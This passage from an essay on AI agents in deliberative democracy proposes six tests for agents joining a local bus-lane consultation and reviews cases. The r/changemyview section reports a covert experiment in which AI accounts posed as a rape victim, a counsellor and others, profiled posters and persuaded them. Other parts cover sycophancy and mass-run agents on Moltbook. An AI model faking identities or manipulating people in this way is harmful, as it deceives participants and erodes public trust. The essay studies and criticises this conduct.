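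An agent can also change position too easily. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to support their users' views. The researchers had a model write first-person biographies of a conservative and a liberal, then gave these biographies to a model and asked whether it would personally prefer a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. The answers followed the politics of the biography. The Station Road organisers could run a similar check by sending the agent the same objection twice, once from a self-described driver and once from a self-described bus passenger.

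The signs of failure in the table are examples. Any of them could have an innocent explanation, so they are grounds for looking further.

| Test | Question to ask about the agent | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Does it make taking part easier or harder for anyone the decision affects? | A comparison of those who comment with those who use the street; counts of people who start a comment and give up; trials with screen readers and plain-language versions | Bus passengers stop commenting after the agent arrives |
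| Equal voice | Does it take up more room than one participant would, or give some people's words more weight? | Counts of posts per operator instead of per account; the order in which comments appear; a check of which comments reach the summary | One operator's accounts write a third of the comments |
| Openness to question | Can anyone challenge what it asserts and get an answer? | A log of challenges and replies; the sources behind its figures; a named person who takes the questions it cannot answer | It repeats "six minutes" after a resident has disputed the figure, and nobody replies |
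| Sincerity | Do its stated identity and purpose match its instructions? | The operator's disclosure; the instructions themselves; the agent's posts on other sites | It describes shifts at a hospital where it has never worked |
| Freedom from coercion and manipulation | Can people refuse what it urges without penalty, and would it still persuade them if they knew its methods? | The personal data it uses; the messages it sends to different people; complaints | It warns only elderly residents that they may miss an ambulance |
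| Change of position for reasons | When it or the residents change position, does a reason explain the change? | Views and reasons that residents give privately before and after; trials with sound and empty objections | It gives way to whoever repeats a point most often |

### An earlier version with four conditions

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) had already applied four of Habermas's presuppositions to conversational AI. At the time, developers mostly tried to make chatbots acceptable by removing individual harms, such as slurs and stereotypes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought this left open what good speech would be. They argued that the answer depends on what a conversation is for, and described separate ideals for science, democratic debate and storytelling.

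Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's main value for democratic debate was civility, which they understood as communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. In a footnote, they set out a more demanding version based on Habermas's four conditions. They wrote that the design of language technologies can approximate these conditions, but they did not work out how anyone would check whether it does.

The four conditions match the tests of access, equal voice, sincerity and freedom from coercion. The other two tests, openness to question and change of position for reasons, are additions that concern what happens after somebody disagrees. The paper does touch on the duty to give reasons, listing a willingness to explain and justify oneself among the virtues that different theories of democracy tend to stress.

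Its analysis of kinds of utterance is more useful for the sincerity test than the footnote is. Following Austin and the philosopher John Searle, it distinguishes five kinds, each with its own standard of success. "The council counted traffic in May" is a statement, which is true or false. "I'm worried about my mother's appointments" expresses a feeling, but an agent that posts it has no mother and may not be worried. "We will publish the data on Friday" is a promise, which somebody has to keep. The paper advised caution about letting agents express feelings or make promises. Its doubts about promises concerned agents that could neither remember what they had said nor act on it. An agent that keeps records and has permission to publish the data could reasonably promise to do so.

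Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also held that conversational agents are not citizens, at least not yet, and have no right to free speech. People need not tolerate opinions an agent claims to have, but the agent should follow the norms of democratic debate. The six tests adopt this one-sided arrangement, giving rights to residents and duties to the agent and its operator.

### Presupposition or blueprint

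The political theorist Marit Hammond raises a serious objection to the idea that designers can approximate Habermas's conditions. Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions are legitimate when they come out of public reasoning among equals. Hammond argues in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* (2025) that it began as a theory of legitimacy and turned into a method for running events. Organisers of citizens' assemblies choose members by lot to secure equality, hand out information to improve the reasoning, and employ facilitators to keep things fair, as if they could build an ideal speech situation from parts.

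For Habermas, though, people who argue only suppose that the ideal conditions hold, and in *Between Facts and Norms* he wrote that such suppositions do not involve "any kind of correspondence or comparison between idea and reality". A test is such a comparison. On this view, an organiser who marks a forum against the ideal wrongly treats the participants' assumption as a goal they can approach.

Habermas gave a related answer to the American philosopher Joshua Cohen, who had described an ideal procedure of deliberation and wanted social institutions to mirror it as far as possible. Habermas declined to treat the procedure as a model for all institutions, because it "must be embedded in contexts it cannot itself regulate". The Station Road page, for example, depends on what people say at the bus stop, what the local paper prints, and whether residents trust the council. The council does not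 control any of this and should not try to, because imposing its procedure there too would steer the opinion it had set out to hear.

In 2005 Habermas called it "puzzling" that researchers had turned his standard into a list of criteria for scoring debates. In *Interview with Jürgen Habermas* (2018), for *The Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy*, he described the usual reading of the ideal speech situation as a "persistent misunderstanding". He recommended looking at the democratic process over the long term and "as a whole", so that no single forum has to meet the standard. He later included a shortened version in his German book *Ein neuer Strukturwandel der Öffentlichkeit und die deliberative Politik* (2022).

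Hammond also objects on political grounds that a well-run event can look like public reasoning when the sponsor has already chosen the question. She quotes Habermas's remark that parliaments, which convene for a sitting with a negotiated agenda, are better at dealing with problems than at discovering them, and she extends it to citizens' assemblies. It also applies to a consultation. The agent could handle every comment on the bus lane faultlessly, even though many residents would rather have asked why the hospital moved to the edge of town.

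Her deeper worry is domination that people do not notice. If an ideology makes an arrangement look natural, those who suffer under it may not object, and no inspector can be sure of having found every case. She concludes that deliberative democracy is a political culture in which citizens expect reasons from those in power and keep challenging the reasons they are given. She thinks such a culture might do better without any model deliberations.

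Most of this is right as a reading of Habermas, and it means that no forum can be certified as ideal, but forums can still be tested. Habermas wrote in his 2022 essay that institutions "must not openly and enduringly repudiate" the idealised assumptions that citizens make. If institutions can repudiate those assumptions, people can find out when they have. When a resident learns that one operator wrote half the comments, she compares what she assumed with what happened. The organisers could have made the same comparison earlier.

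Habermas had also done something similar. *Political Communication in Media Society* (2006) defends the use of his model in empirical research and names two conditions under which mass media can support public reasoning. The media system must be independent of the powers around it, and there must be feedback between what informed elites say and how civil society responds. Anyone can check a real newspaper or broadcaster against these conditions.

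Logos' *Habermas's Case for Democracy* calls Habermas's method "immanent critique", which means drawing out the norms a practice already implies instead of importing them from outside. A council that invites comments implies that it will read them and that they might affect the outcome. Testing the consultation for equal voice holds the council to something it has already suggested.

Besides, an organiser who refuses to have a standard still has to make design choices. The comments must appear in some order, and the site must have some rule about who can open an account. Hammond is right that these choices steer the discussion, but the organiser has to make them anyway, and an organiser who uses the tests at least has to look at their effects.

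The philosopher Raymond Geuss rejects even Habermas's presupposition, writing in The Point that he certainly does not assume the "power of the better argument" when he talks with supporters of Brexit. He argues that people who have taken a public position do not like to admit a mistake, and that for many voters Brexit had become a matter of identity. Habermas could answer that Geuss assumes argument can persuade his own readers, and that his conversations with Brexiteers may not be discourse at all. But Geuss's remark about public positions is plausible, and it is a good reason to collect residents' views privately when testing whether reasons led them to change position.

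### Mouffe on conflict

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, thinks the ideal does harm even as a goal. In "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?" (1999) and *The Democratic Paradox*, she argues that better discussion cannot remove political conflict, because any settlement makes one view of common life dominant and excludes others. On her account, discussion even depends on the obstacles Habermas wants to remove, since words acquire a stable meaning only when one way of using them has prevailed. "Safety" on Station Road might mean clear sightlines to a driver and slower traffic to a parent. If the council's form defines safety as "fewer collisions per year", the council has already favoured one use of the word over others.

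Mouffe's main complaint is that if the council presents its result as what reasonable people concluded, the losers look unreasonable as well as outvoted, and the winners' power looks natural. She would rather give conflict a legitimate outlet, so that potential enemies become adversaries who fight hard while accepting each other's right to fight.

Deliberative democrats reply that Habermas also expected lasting conflict, since people who are convinced they are right argue harder. Habermas also wrote that a democratic culture begins when people regard political adversaries as opponents and no longer as enemies, which is very close to what Mouffe wants. Hammond concludes that the two camps must agree, since both want citizens to expose hidden power.

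That goes too far. Habermas thought political disputes could bring people closer to correct solutions, while Mouffe denies that the deepest disputes have a rational solution. The bus lane dispute probably contains both kinds of question. There is an answer to whether the lane saves three minutes or six, but there may be no answer that everyone could accept to the question of whom a street is for. Mouffe's position also has a difficulty, because if every settlement excludes somebody, she needs a reason to object to some exclusions more than others. The most obvious reason is that the excluded never had a fair chance to object, which is a deliberative reason.

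Her criticism is most useful against agents that hide disagreement. An agent that reports "broad support for a safer street" makes the driver and the parent appear to agree by using one word for two demands. The organisers should treat that as a failure of equal voice, and they should not credit the agent just because many people changed sides. Sharoff mentions a proposal to train language models as devil's advocates that raise objections to an emerging consensus. This might prevent a group from agreeing too early, but the organisers would still need to find the residents who hold those objections.

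### Young and Sanders on who argues well

The American political theorists Iris Young and Lynn Sanders were more concerned with who does well in a calm, orderly argument. People learn to argue that way at university and in certain jobs. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young argued that treating this style as the mark of a good contribution favours people who have learned it. Fraser had made a similar point about the manners of the early public sphere. Young also distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, where they are present but others do not take them seriously. Of the six tests, access covers external exclusion and equal voice covers internal exclusion.

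Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), complained that deliberative theorists assumed mutual respect without investigating whether it existed. She pointed to research showing that on American juries, men talked more than women and jurors tended to choose men of higher status to lead them. She wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their experiences without first turning them into a proposal that suits everyone.

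Deliberative theorists have largely conceded the point about style. In a 2017 review of the research, Nicole Curato and colleagues found that deliberation is compatible with many forms of communication besides formal argument. The 2018 interview with Habermas discusses what stories, emotions and rhetoric contribute, and his rules already gave everyone the right to express needs.

They have a weaker answer to the objection about status. A forum can welcome stories that its readers then skip. Habermas acknowledged that people need a certain level of social equality before they will take part voluntarily. He described a vicious circle in which poorer citizens stop voting because their lives do not improve, and parties then neglect them because they do not vote. A consultation page cannot break that circle, however well its agent behaves.

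AI could reduce the disadvantage or make it worse. Sharoff reports on iDem, an EU-funded project that develops language tools for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. Its researchers assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that between 92 and 96 per cent of the sentences needed simplifying. In one example, a model changed a sentence giving male "life expectancy at birth" as 76.8 years to say that baby boys were expected to live 77 years. The simpler sentence gains many readers and loses little precision, though the same rounding would matter more in a dispute over three minutes or six.

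The danger comes from training texts, which overrepresent the language of educated and powerful groups. Sharoff warns that a model summarising public comments on a development plan may misread or overlook the informal ones. Sharoff predicts this from the training data and has not measured it. Researchers on another EU-funded project, ADDI, did find some measured evidence of uneven treatment in a related task. They had six models predict people's political choices, and the predictions were more accurate for participants who were liberal, college-educated or young. The Station Road organisers could test for such a bias by submitting the same objection as a formal letter and as a hurried message full of spelling mistakes, then checking whether both reach the summary.

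Sharoff also suggests using models to turn personal stories into structured arguments that institutions will recognise. That would help people whose comments officials would otherwise ignore, but it gives in to the prejudice Young criticised because it changes the speaker's words rather than the officials' habits. The eighty-year-old woman's comment that she cannot stand at a bus stop for twenty minutes might become "inadequate seating reduces accessibility for older users", which is accurate but much easier to forget. If the council uses such a tool, it should show her the new version, let her refuse it, and publish her own words beside it.

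### Finding faults and comparing designs

The tests are still defensible as a way to find distortions and compare designs. A failure is usually more informative than a pass. If the records show that one operator ran forty accounts, residents have learned something definite about the discussion. Without such evidence, there may have been no false accounts, or the operator may have been careful. Nobody can be certain of having found every form of pressure, so passing all six tests does not prove that a forum is free of it, and the council should not advertise its page as meeting Habermas's standard. Good results on one test also do not cancel bad results on another. For example, excellent plain-language summaries do not make up for an invented nurse. This is one reason to be careful with any single numerical score.

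Two designs can be compared even if neither is close to the ideal. Suppose the council cannot decide whether the agent should answer challenges itself or pass them to the council's engineer. It could randomly assign residents to one of two versions of the page, then compare how many challenges received an answer with a source, how long the answers took, and which residents went on commenting. The version with the engineer might do better on openness to question and worse on access if the engineer's replies were accurate but too technical for most people to follow.

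Such conflicts between the tests are common. Requiring proof of identity would make it harder to run forty false accounts, which helps sincerity and equal voice. It would also keep out residents who have no papers or who fear their landlord will see what they wrote. The tests can reveal this exclusion, but they include no rule for weighing it against the benefit, so the council has to choose and should publish its reasons.

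It should also let other people apply the tests. Hammond draws on Andrew Knops, who describes political argument as a network of partial, imperfect exchanges in which people can correct earlier faults in later exchanges. This works only if they can see what went wrong. For Station Road, the council would need to publish the agent's posts, the challenges to them and the replies, so that residents can dispute its findings and propose tests of their own. Some may answer that the agent behaved well and the council asked the wrong question. The council should report this objection with its other findings, since none of the six tests would have revealed it.

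## Deciding whether an AI agent may take part as a speaker

The six tests are for an agent that contributes to the discussion, so the council must first decide whether the agent on the Station Road page should be a contributor. That depends partly on whether an agent can make a claim and answer for it, as a resident can, and partly on whether residents know who is speaking, which they often cannot tell from the comments.

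### Can an agent stand behind what it posts?

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that an agent cannot raise validity claims of its own. He starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the speaker's use of it. Habermas extended the idea to communicative competence, the practical knowledge people need to make claims that others can accept or reject. Monti grants that language models perform impressively, but he thinks they lack this competence. In his view, a claim to truth depends on a relation to the natural world, a claim to rightness on a relation to other people, and a claim to sincerity on an inner life. He holds that models have none of these, although they learn from text written by people who had all three.

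On truth, Monti writes that a model's factual statements have only a probabilistic relation to the statements in its training texts, and that the model has no experience to check its statements against. This describes a chatbot answering from memory better than an agent with access to data. The Station Road agent could download this morning's arrival times and recalculate the saving. It has no first-hand experience of the buses, but the council's engineer may have none either, and most residents also rely on others for information about traffic.

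Monti's argument about explanation is stronger. A model asked where it got the six minutes may give a plausible account that has little to do with how it arrived at the number. He sees some value in systems that show which sources influenced an answer, but doubts that this would make them equal partners in a dialogue. For a consultation, the sources may be enough. If the arrival times support the figure, residents can accept it without deciding what the agent believes.

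Rightness is harder for an agent. Monti holds that judging whether a speech act is appropriate depends on social relations among people who share a lifeworld. The agent does not pay council tax, sit in traffic or visit anyone in hospital. Under Habermas's principle (D), a norm needs the approval of everyone it affects, and the lane does not affect the agent. Its approval therefore adds nothing to the case for the lane, although a reason it supplies may convince people whom the lane does affect. The agent also does not bear the consequences of speaking, whereas a resident who proposes removing her neighbours' parking spaces has to face them afterwards. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, the political theorist Lowry Pressly asks what citizens may lose, as well as gain, when machines become partners in deliberation.

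Monti also argues that a model cannot revise the rules it works under. If its developers ban a word, he writes, the model can neither use the word nor contest the ban. That is too strong, since a model can criticise a restriction while following it, as a civil servant can. But its criticism changes nothing unless someone at the company acts on it. A resident might persuade the agent that the parking spaces matter more than the six minutes, but the next day it could argue for the lane again because its instructions had not changed.

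As for sincerity, Monti says that models have no inner states and that their expressions of feeling result from design. The council can still compare an agent's words with its conduct, but it may not find a consistent character. Monti cites research suggesting that a model has no stable values and expresses different ones in different contexts. An agent that posts "I care about cyclists" on Station Road might argue for faster traffic in the next town. The council would be sensible to forbid agents from claiming feelings or personal experience, since nobody could show that such claims were sincere.

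Other philosophers think that machines can speak in a functional sense, without a human kind of mind. In "What Might Machines Mean?" (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that artificial speakers can perform speech acts under certain conditions. They base speaker meaning on objectives, which they think a machine can have. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn are more cautious in "AI Assertion". They hold that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and if others can sanction it. On their view, a model trained to give correct answers may meet the first condition, but current models fail the second, so the obstacle is the agent's social position rather than its lack of experience. A forum could partly remove this obstacle by keeping a public record of each agent's errors and restricting agents with bad records, although it is doubtful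 that this would matter to an agent as disgrace matters to a person.

The sociologist Elena Esposito, quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*, asks whether an exchange with an algorithm is communication at all or whether the concept needs to change. A more conservative answer is that an agent's claims belong to the person or firm behind it. According to Briefly's *EFF to Court*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, similarly argues that a chatbot's outputs reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users. The group wants to protect those outputs from censorship, but if they are a firm's speech, it should also be harder for the firm to disown them when a resident shows that they are false.

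American law has not settled whether AI output counts as speech. In a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. *The Listener’s First Amendment* argues from this case that courts should ask about the rights of the audience instead of asking whether the machine is a speaker. Similarly, residents in a forum may have good reason to want an agent's analysis of the bus data, whether or not it counts as anyone's speech.

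Suppose a resident discovers that the six-minute figure came from a traffic count on a different street. On Monti's account, the agent never made a genuine claim, so it has none to withdraw, and residents should have treated the post like an unsigned leaflet. That is good advice for readers, but several hundred people have already read the figure, and the bus company that set up the agent would benefit from the conclusion that nobody had claimed anything. Monti does not intend this consequence. He had already asked in *AI enters public discourse* what moral responsibilities arise when text from language models enters public deliberation.

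On the functional view, the agent made a factual claim and ought to correct it. It might do so within a minute and give the right count, which is better than most human commenters do. But it may be unable to say whether the company gave it the wrong count on purpose, and if it repeats the error elsewhere, it has no reputation among its neighbours to lose.

If the claim belongs to the company, then the company has to correct the figure, explain where it came from and accept any penalty. It may struggle to explain the figure, because perhaps no employee saw it before the agent posted it. But it can still take responsibility, as a newspaper does for a freelancer's article. One example is *Democracy Needs AI That Listens*, an essay by the Taiwanese technologist and former digital minister Audrey Tang. It opens with the words "I did not write the piece that follows" and credits an AI called jdd-kami.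 Tang also names the two people who look after the AI, so a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to ask.

This is the most useful of the three views for an organiser because it leaves open whether a model can assert anything and gives residents somebody to question. The council could require a named person or organisation to adopt each post by an agent as their own, and publish any post that nobody adopts as background material. Either way, the agent should not get a vote, and the council should not count its support for the lane with that of residents.

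### What happened on r/changemyview

Such a rule works only if people know which posts come from agents. In the winter of 2024–25, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well language models could persuade people who did not know that a model had written the replies. They ran the test on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta", and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion.

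*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary by the anonymous research team, describes the procedure. Software removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the treatment. For each post, models drafted sixteen replies. Another model ranked these in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher read each reply before it was posted to check that it was not harmful.

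| Version | What the models had to work with | Replies that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% (12–23) |
| Personalization | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a model from up to 100 earlier posts and comments | 18% (13–25) |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14) |
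| Human baseline | Ordinary direct replies by members | 3% (2–3) |

Profiling the posters was the most intrusive part of the study, and it made almost no measurable difference. The comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left only 478. If unconvinced or irritated posters were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8 per cent. That is still well above the human baseline, though the two figures count comments differently. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, which makes the general result easy to believe.

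The experiment became notorious for the people its accounts pretended to be. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), these included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* adds that the supposed victim was a man who played down the trauma of his own assault. The researcher checking for harm had approved these stories.

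They were part of a wider pattern. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them. They had a language model label each comment and then checked samples by hand. In 43 per cent of the comments, the account claimed a social identity, a profession or a personal history. In 65 per cent it appealed to first-hand experience, and in 75 per cent to outside sources such as laws and research. Jaidka and Ahmed say that the comments appealed to authority far more than human replies on the forum did in earlier studies, though they did not compare the agents with people in the same threads.

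These figures do not show how much of the persuasion depended on the lies. The archive does not show which version produced which comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with an invented identity received more deltas. Some deltas probably went to sound arguments. The team's summary reproduces a discussion about paying teachers more if their subjects are hard to staff. The poster gave a delta for the argument that unequal pay would breed resentment between departments and steer pupils towards the subjects that pay best. That argument is equally good whoever makes it, but a poster who changed his mind because an invented counsellor described her clients was relying on evidence that did not exist.

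The results are mixed on the test of whether people change position for reasons. The experiment clearly failed on sincerity. It also failed on openness to question, since a poster who asked the counsellor about her clients could only have received more fiction. It failed on equal voice because a single team ran some 34 accounts that looked like separate people, and on manipulation because the accounts used personal profiles that posters did not know about and could not refuse. The researchers explained that disclosing the use of AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". That may well be true, but a speaker who depends on the audience not knowing who is speaking cannot be engaged in communicative action.

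The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university, whose ethics commission had already given the lead researcher a formal warning. At first the university defended the work, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer said it was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then announced that the results would not be published. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the ethics committee planned stricter reviews and that Reddit had improved its detection tools. Swissinfo quotes an official who was concerned that the profiling might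 have broken data protection law.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. They did learn something important, since by their account no member ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. But the bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), points out that people in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about even low risks. There were other ways to study the question. The moderators had helped with earlier research, and OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. The Zurich team could also have asked members to agree to a period in which any reply might come from AI, although people on their guard would have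 behaved somewhat differently.

Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the study had damaged the forum itself. "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" she asked. This harm extends to members the accounts never addressed. A real survivor of sexual assault who tells her story on r/changemyview now faces readers who suspect a machine made it up.

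### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, a site much like Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026, seemed to avoid this problem by reversing the usual rule. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that only verified AI agents may post there, while people may only watch. Most of the agents run on a program called OpenClaw, which activates them every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days they were debating their own consciousness, issuing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

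The site's size is hard to state because so many accounts were inactive. It listed more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) found about 185,000 active ones, which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

Even the active accounts were not independent participants. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz discovered that the site's database was open to anyone. Wiz found that only about 17,000 human accounts were operating the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit the rate of registration, so one person could register any number of agents with a simple automated loop. People could also post directly under an agent's name, the reverse of what happened on r/changemyview, where agents had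 posed as people.

Li tried to work out how much of the activity was automatic from the timing of each agent's posts. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas one whose owner keeps prompting it should not. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to judge, 27 per cent had regular timing, 37 per cent had irregular timing and the rest fell in between. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 88 per cent had irregular timing.

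Irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human prompting, and Li goes too far in calling the most famous episodes "overwhelmingly human-driven". Of the six he traced, three began with irregular accounts and one with an account of mixed timing. The other two began with accounts that had posted too little to classify. None clearly started with an agent acting alone, but that does not prove people started them all. His evidence of mass posting is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all the comments in his data, with gaps of about 12 seconds between them.

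In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 2.8 million comments from the first three weeks and classed 62 per cent as low in substance. Most of these were pleasantries, advertising or stock phrases, but the total includes the 14 per cent of all comments to which their software could not assign a topic. Under 5 per cent of posts fell into the same category. The most active 1 per cent of agents accounted for 76 per cent of all posts and comments. De Marzo and colleagues found similarly unequal activity in human communities.

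The lack of replies is more telling. In Li's data, 94 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and an agent that commented on another's post almost never received a comment in return. Habermas's discourse begins when somebody objects and the speaker has to answer, which seldom happened on Moltbook. Dube and colleagues explain this by how the software works. An agent's writing depends mainly on the text in front of it at that moment, including its instructions, the current thread and a file describing its personality. Agents have no lasting memory of their social interactions, so one that appears to have learned from another may only be reusing words it has just read. These findings concern one program on a badly secured site in its first weeks, and agents with better memories and a definite question to discuss might do better.

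Meta, the owner of Facebook, soon bought the site, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported on 11 March. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that the deal brought the site's two founders into Meta's AI research unit. FutureParty, a newsletter, reported that existing users could stay for now, but probably not for long. Meta has since set out a larger plan for its own agent, Muse. Yildirim (2026), in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as wanting "billions of Muses in a network at scale". He described them as getting things done for people and businesses, but how they will work together is still unclear. If such agents also start to comment on public questions, a forum will need to know whom each one is working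 for.

### What a forum can allow

A forum can ban agents outright. In *AI Agents and the Public Sphere*, Čerepinko uses Habermas's ideas to argue that AI agents and automated content are destroying the conditions for democratic debate. That argument would support a ban. He notes that bots generate over half of all internet traffic, but this includes activity such as search engines indexing pages, so the figure is weak evidence of how many comments come from machines.

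The rules of r/changemyview forbade AI-generated comments, as the Zurich researchers acknowledged in the apology that Retraction Watch quotes. One of the moderators said the invented identities also broke Reddit's own rule against misleading impersonation. Neither rule kept the Zurich accounts out, and no forum should expect its members to spot AI-written comments by reading them. The ban was still worth having, because the researchers could not claim to have misunderstood what members expected and the moderators had clear grounds for complaint.

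Banning every comment that AI helped to write would go too far for Station Road. The ban would do badly on the access test because it would penalise residents who use a language model to translate their comments or correct their spelling. The council could instead ask whether a resident read the comment before it was posted and is willing to answer questions about it. If so, the comment is hers, whatever software she used. If software decides what an account posts and when, the account is an agent, and the council can exclude it without silencing anyone.

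The European Union's AI Act requires labelling. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect.

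These duties leave gaps that matter to a consultation. The duty to label public-interest text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A bus company in an EU town could therefore have an employee approve the agent's posts, accept responsibility for them and leave off the label. The Zurich researchers also reviewed every comment, but this did not tell readers who was speaking. The duty applies only to people who use AI in a professional capacity, so a resident who runs twenty agents as a hobby would not be covered. Jaidka and Ahmed point to Article 5 of the Act, which prohibits manipulative AI techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. An agent posing as a nurse in an argument about a bus lane would probably not meet that test. The council should therefore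 write its own labelling rule rather than rely on the law.

Honestly labeling an AI agent can make it harder for the agent to take part in debate. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a fact-checking agent that posted comments on YouTube from an account openly described as AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or a disclosure that they came from a bot. Some users engaged with the later comments, but one just replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Operators who see this will be tempted to drop the label, so a forum that requires labels should make sure its spam filter doesn't remove comments for carrying them.

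A label also doesn't protect readers from being persuaded by a bad argument. A paper by Gallegos and colleagues, listed among the references of *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), is titled "Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects". Labels are still useful because they can tell residents whom to question. "Written by AI" is too little for that purpose, so the label on Station Road should name the operator, link to the agent's instructions and give a contact who will reply.

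The council could also put agents in a separate channel. Moltbook's rule that agents post and people watch is an extreme version, and its history shows that a separate channel needs checks on who is posting in it. A milder version would suit a consultation better. Residents would discuss the lane on the main page, and agents would post their analyses on a second page where anyone could question them. A resident who found a useful argument there could bring it to the main page in her own name. This would keep the agents' data available without letting agents crowd out other comments, and it would prevent anyone from mistaking forty agents for forty neighbours. The council should allow exceptions for people who can take part only through an agent.

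Finally, a forum can limit each person to one agent. This addresses the problem of 17,000 people running 1.5 million accounts, and is especially important if agents speak for absent residents. The council would also need to cap the number of posts, because a single agent can post all night. These limits would not make the agents independent of one another, since agents may describe the lane in the same terms if most residents use the same company's model. Monti fears that the people who design and configure such systems will gain power over the language in which everyone else works out what they want.

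Limiting each person to one agent also requires an identity check, which carries risks for anonymous residents. The council could reduce those risks by having the public library check each resident's address and hand over a single-use registration code, without recording who received which code. The codes would show that each agent belongs to a different resident, but not which one. That would be enough to enforce the limit, though if an agent posted something false, the council could reach its owner only through the account.

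## Using AI as a mediator between human participants

An AI system can also mediate residents' discussion of the bus lane by drafting, summarising or moderating, without arguing for either side. It holds no position of its own, so nobody needs to ask whether it believes in the lane, but it can still affect the result by how it words people's views. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after Habermas's idea, as they understood it, that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions.

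### From private opinions to a group statement

People who use the machine never meet or write to one another. If five residents used it for Station Road, each would spend five minutes writing a private paragraph about the lane. A language model would turn the five paragraphs into sixteen candidate statements, each meant to express what the group has in common. A second, smaller model would predict from each resident's paragraph how that resident would rank the sixteen. The machine would then treat the predicted rankings as ballots and return the winning statement.

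To train the second model, DeepMind had people rank statements and then split each ranking into pairs. The model scores each statement for each person. If one statement scores d points higher than another, the predicted probability that the person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when d is 1. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the preferences people expressed.

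In the trials, the machine repeated this process to produce several statements, and the participants themselves ranked them. Everyone then wrote a private criticism of the winning statement. The machine drafted revised statements from the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner, and the participants ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the winners of the two rounds. Each question took about fifteen minutes. *Habermolt* (2026) reuses the method with AI agents in place of the people.

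### Counting the rankings

The predicted and the real elections both use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. For example, three residents might rank three statements: (A) keep both lanes open to all traffic, (B) try a rush-hour bus lane for six months, and (C) build a permanent bus lane.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A | B | C |
| Bus passenger | C | B | A |
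| Shopkeeper | B | A | C |

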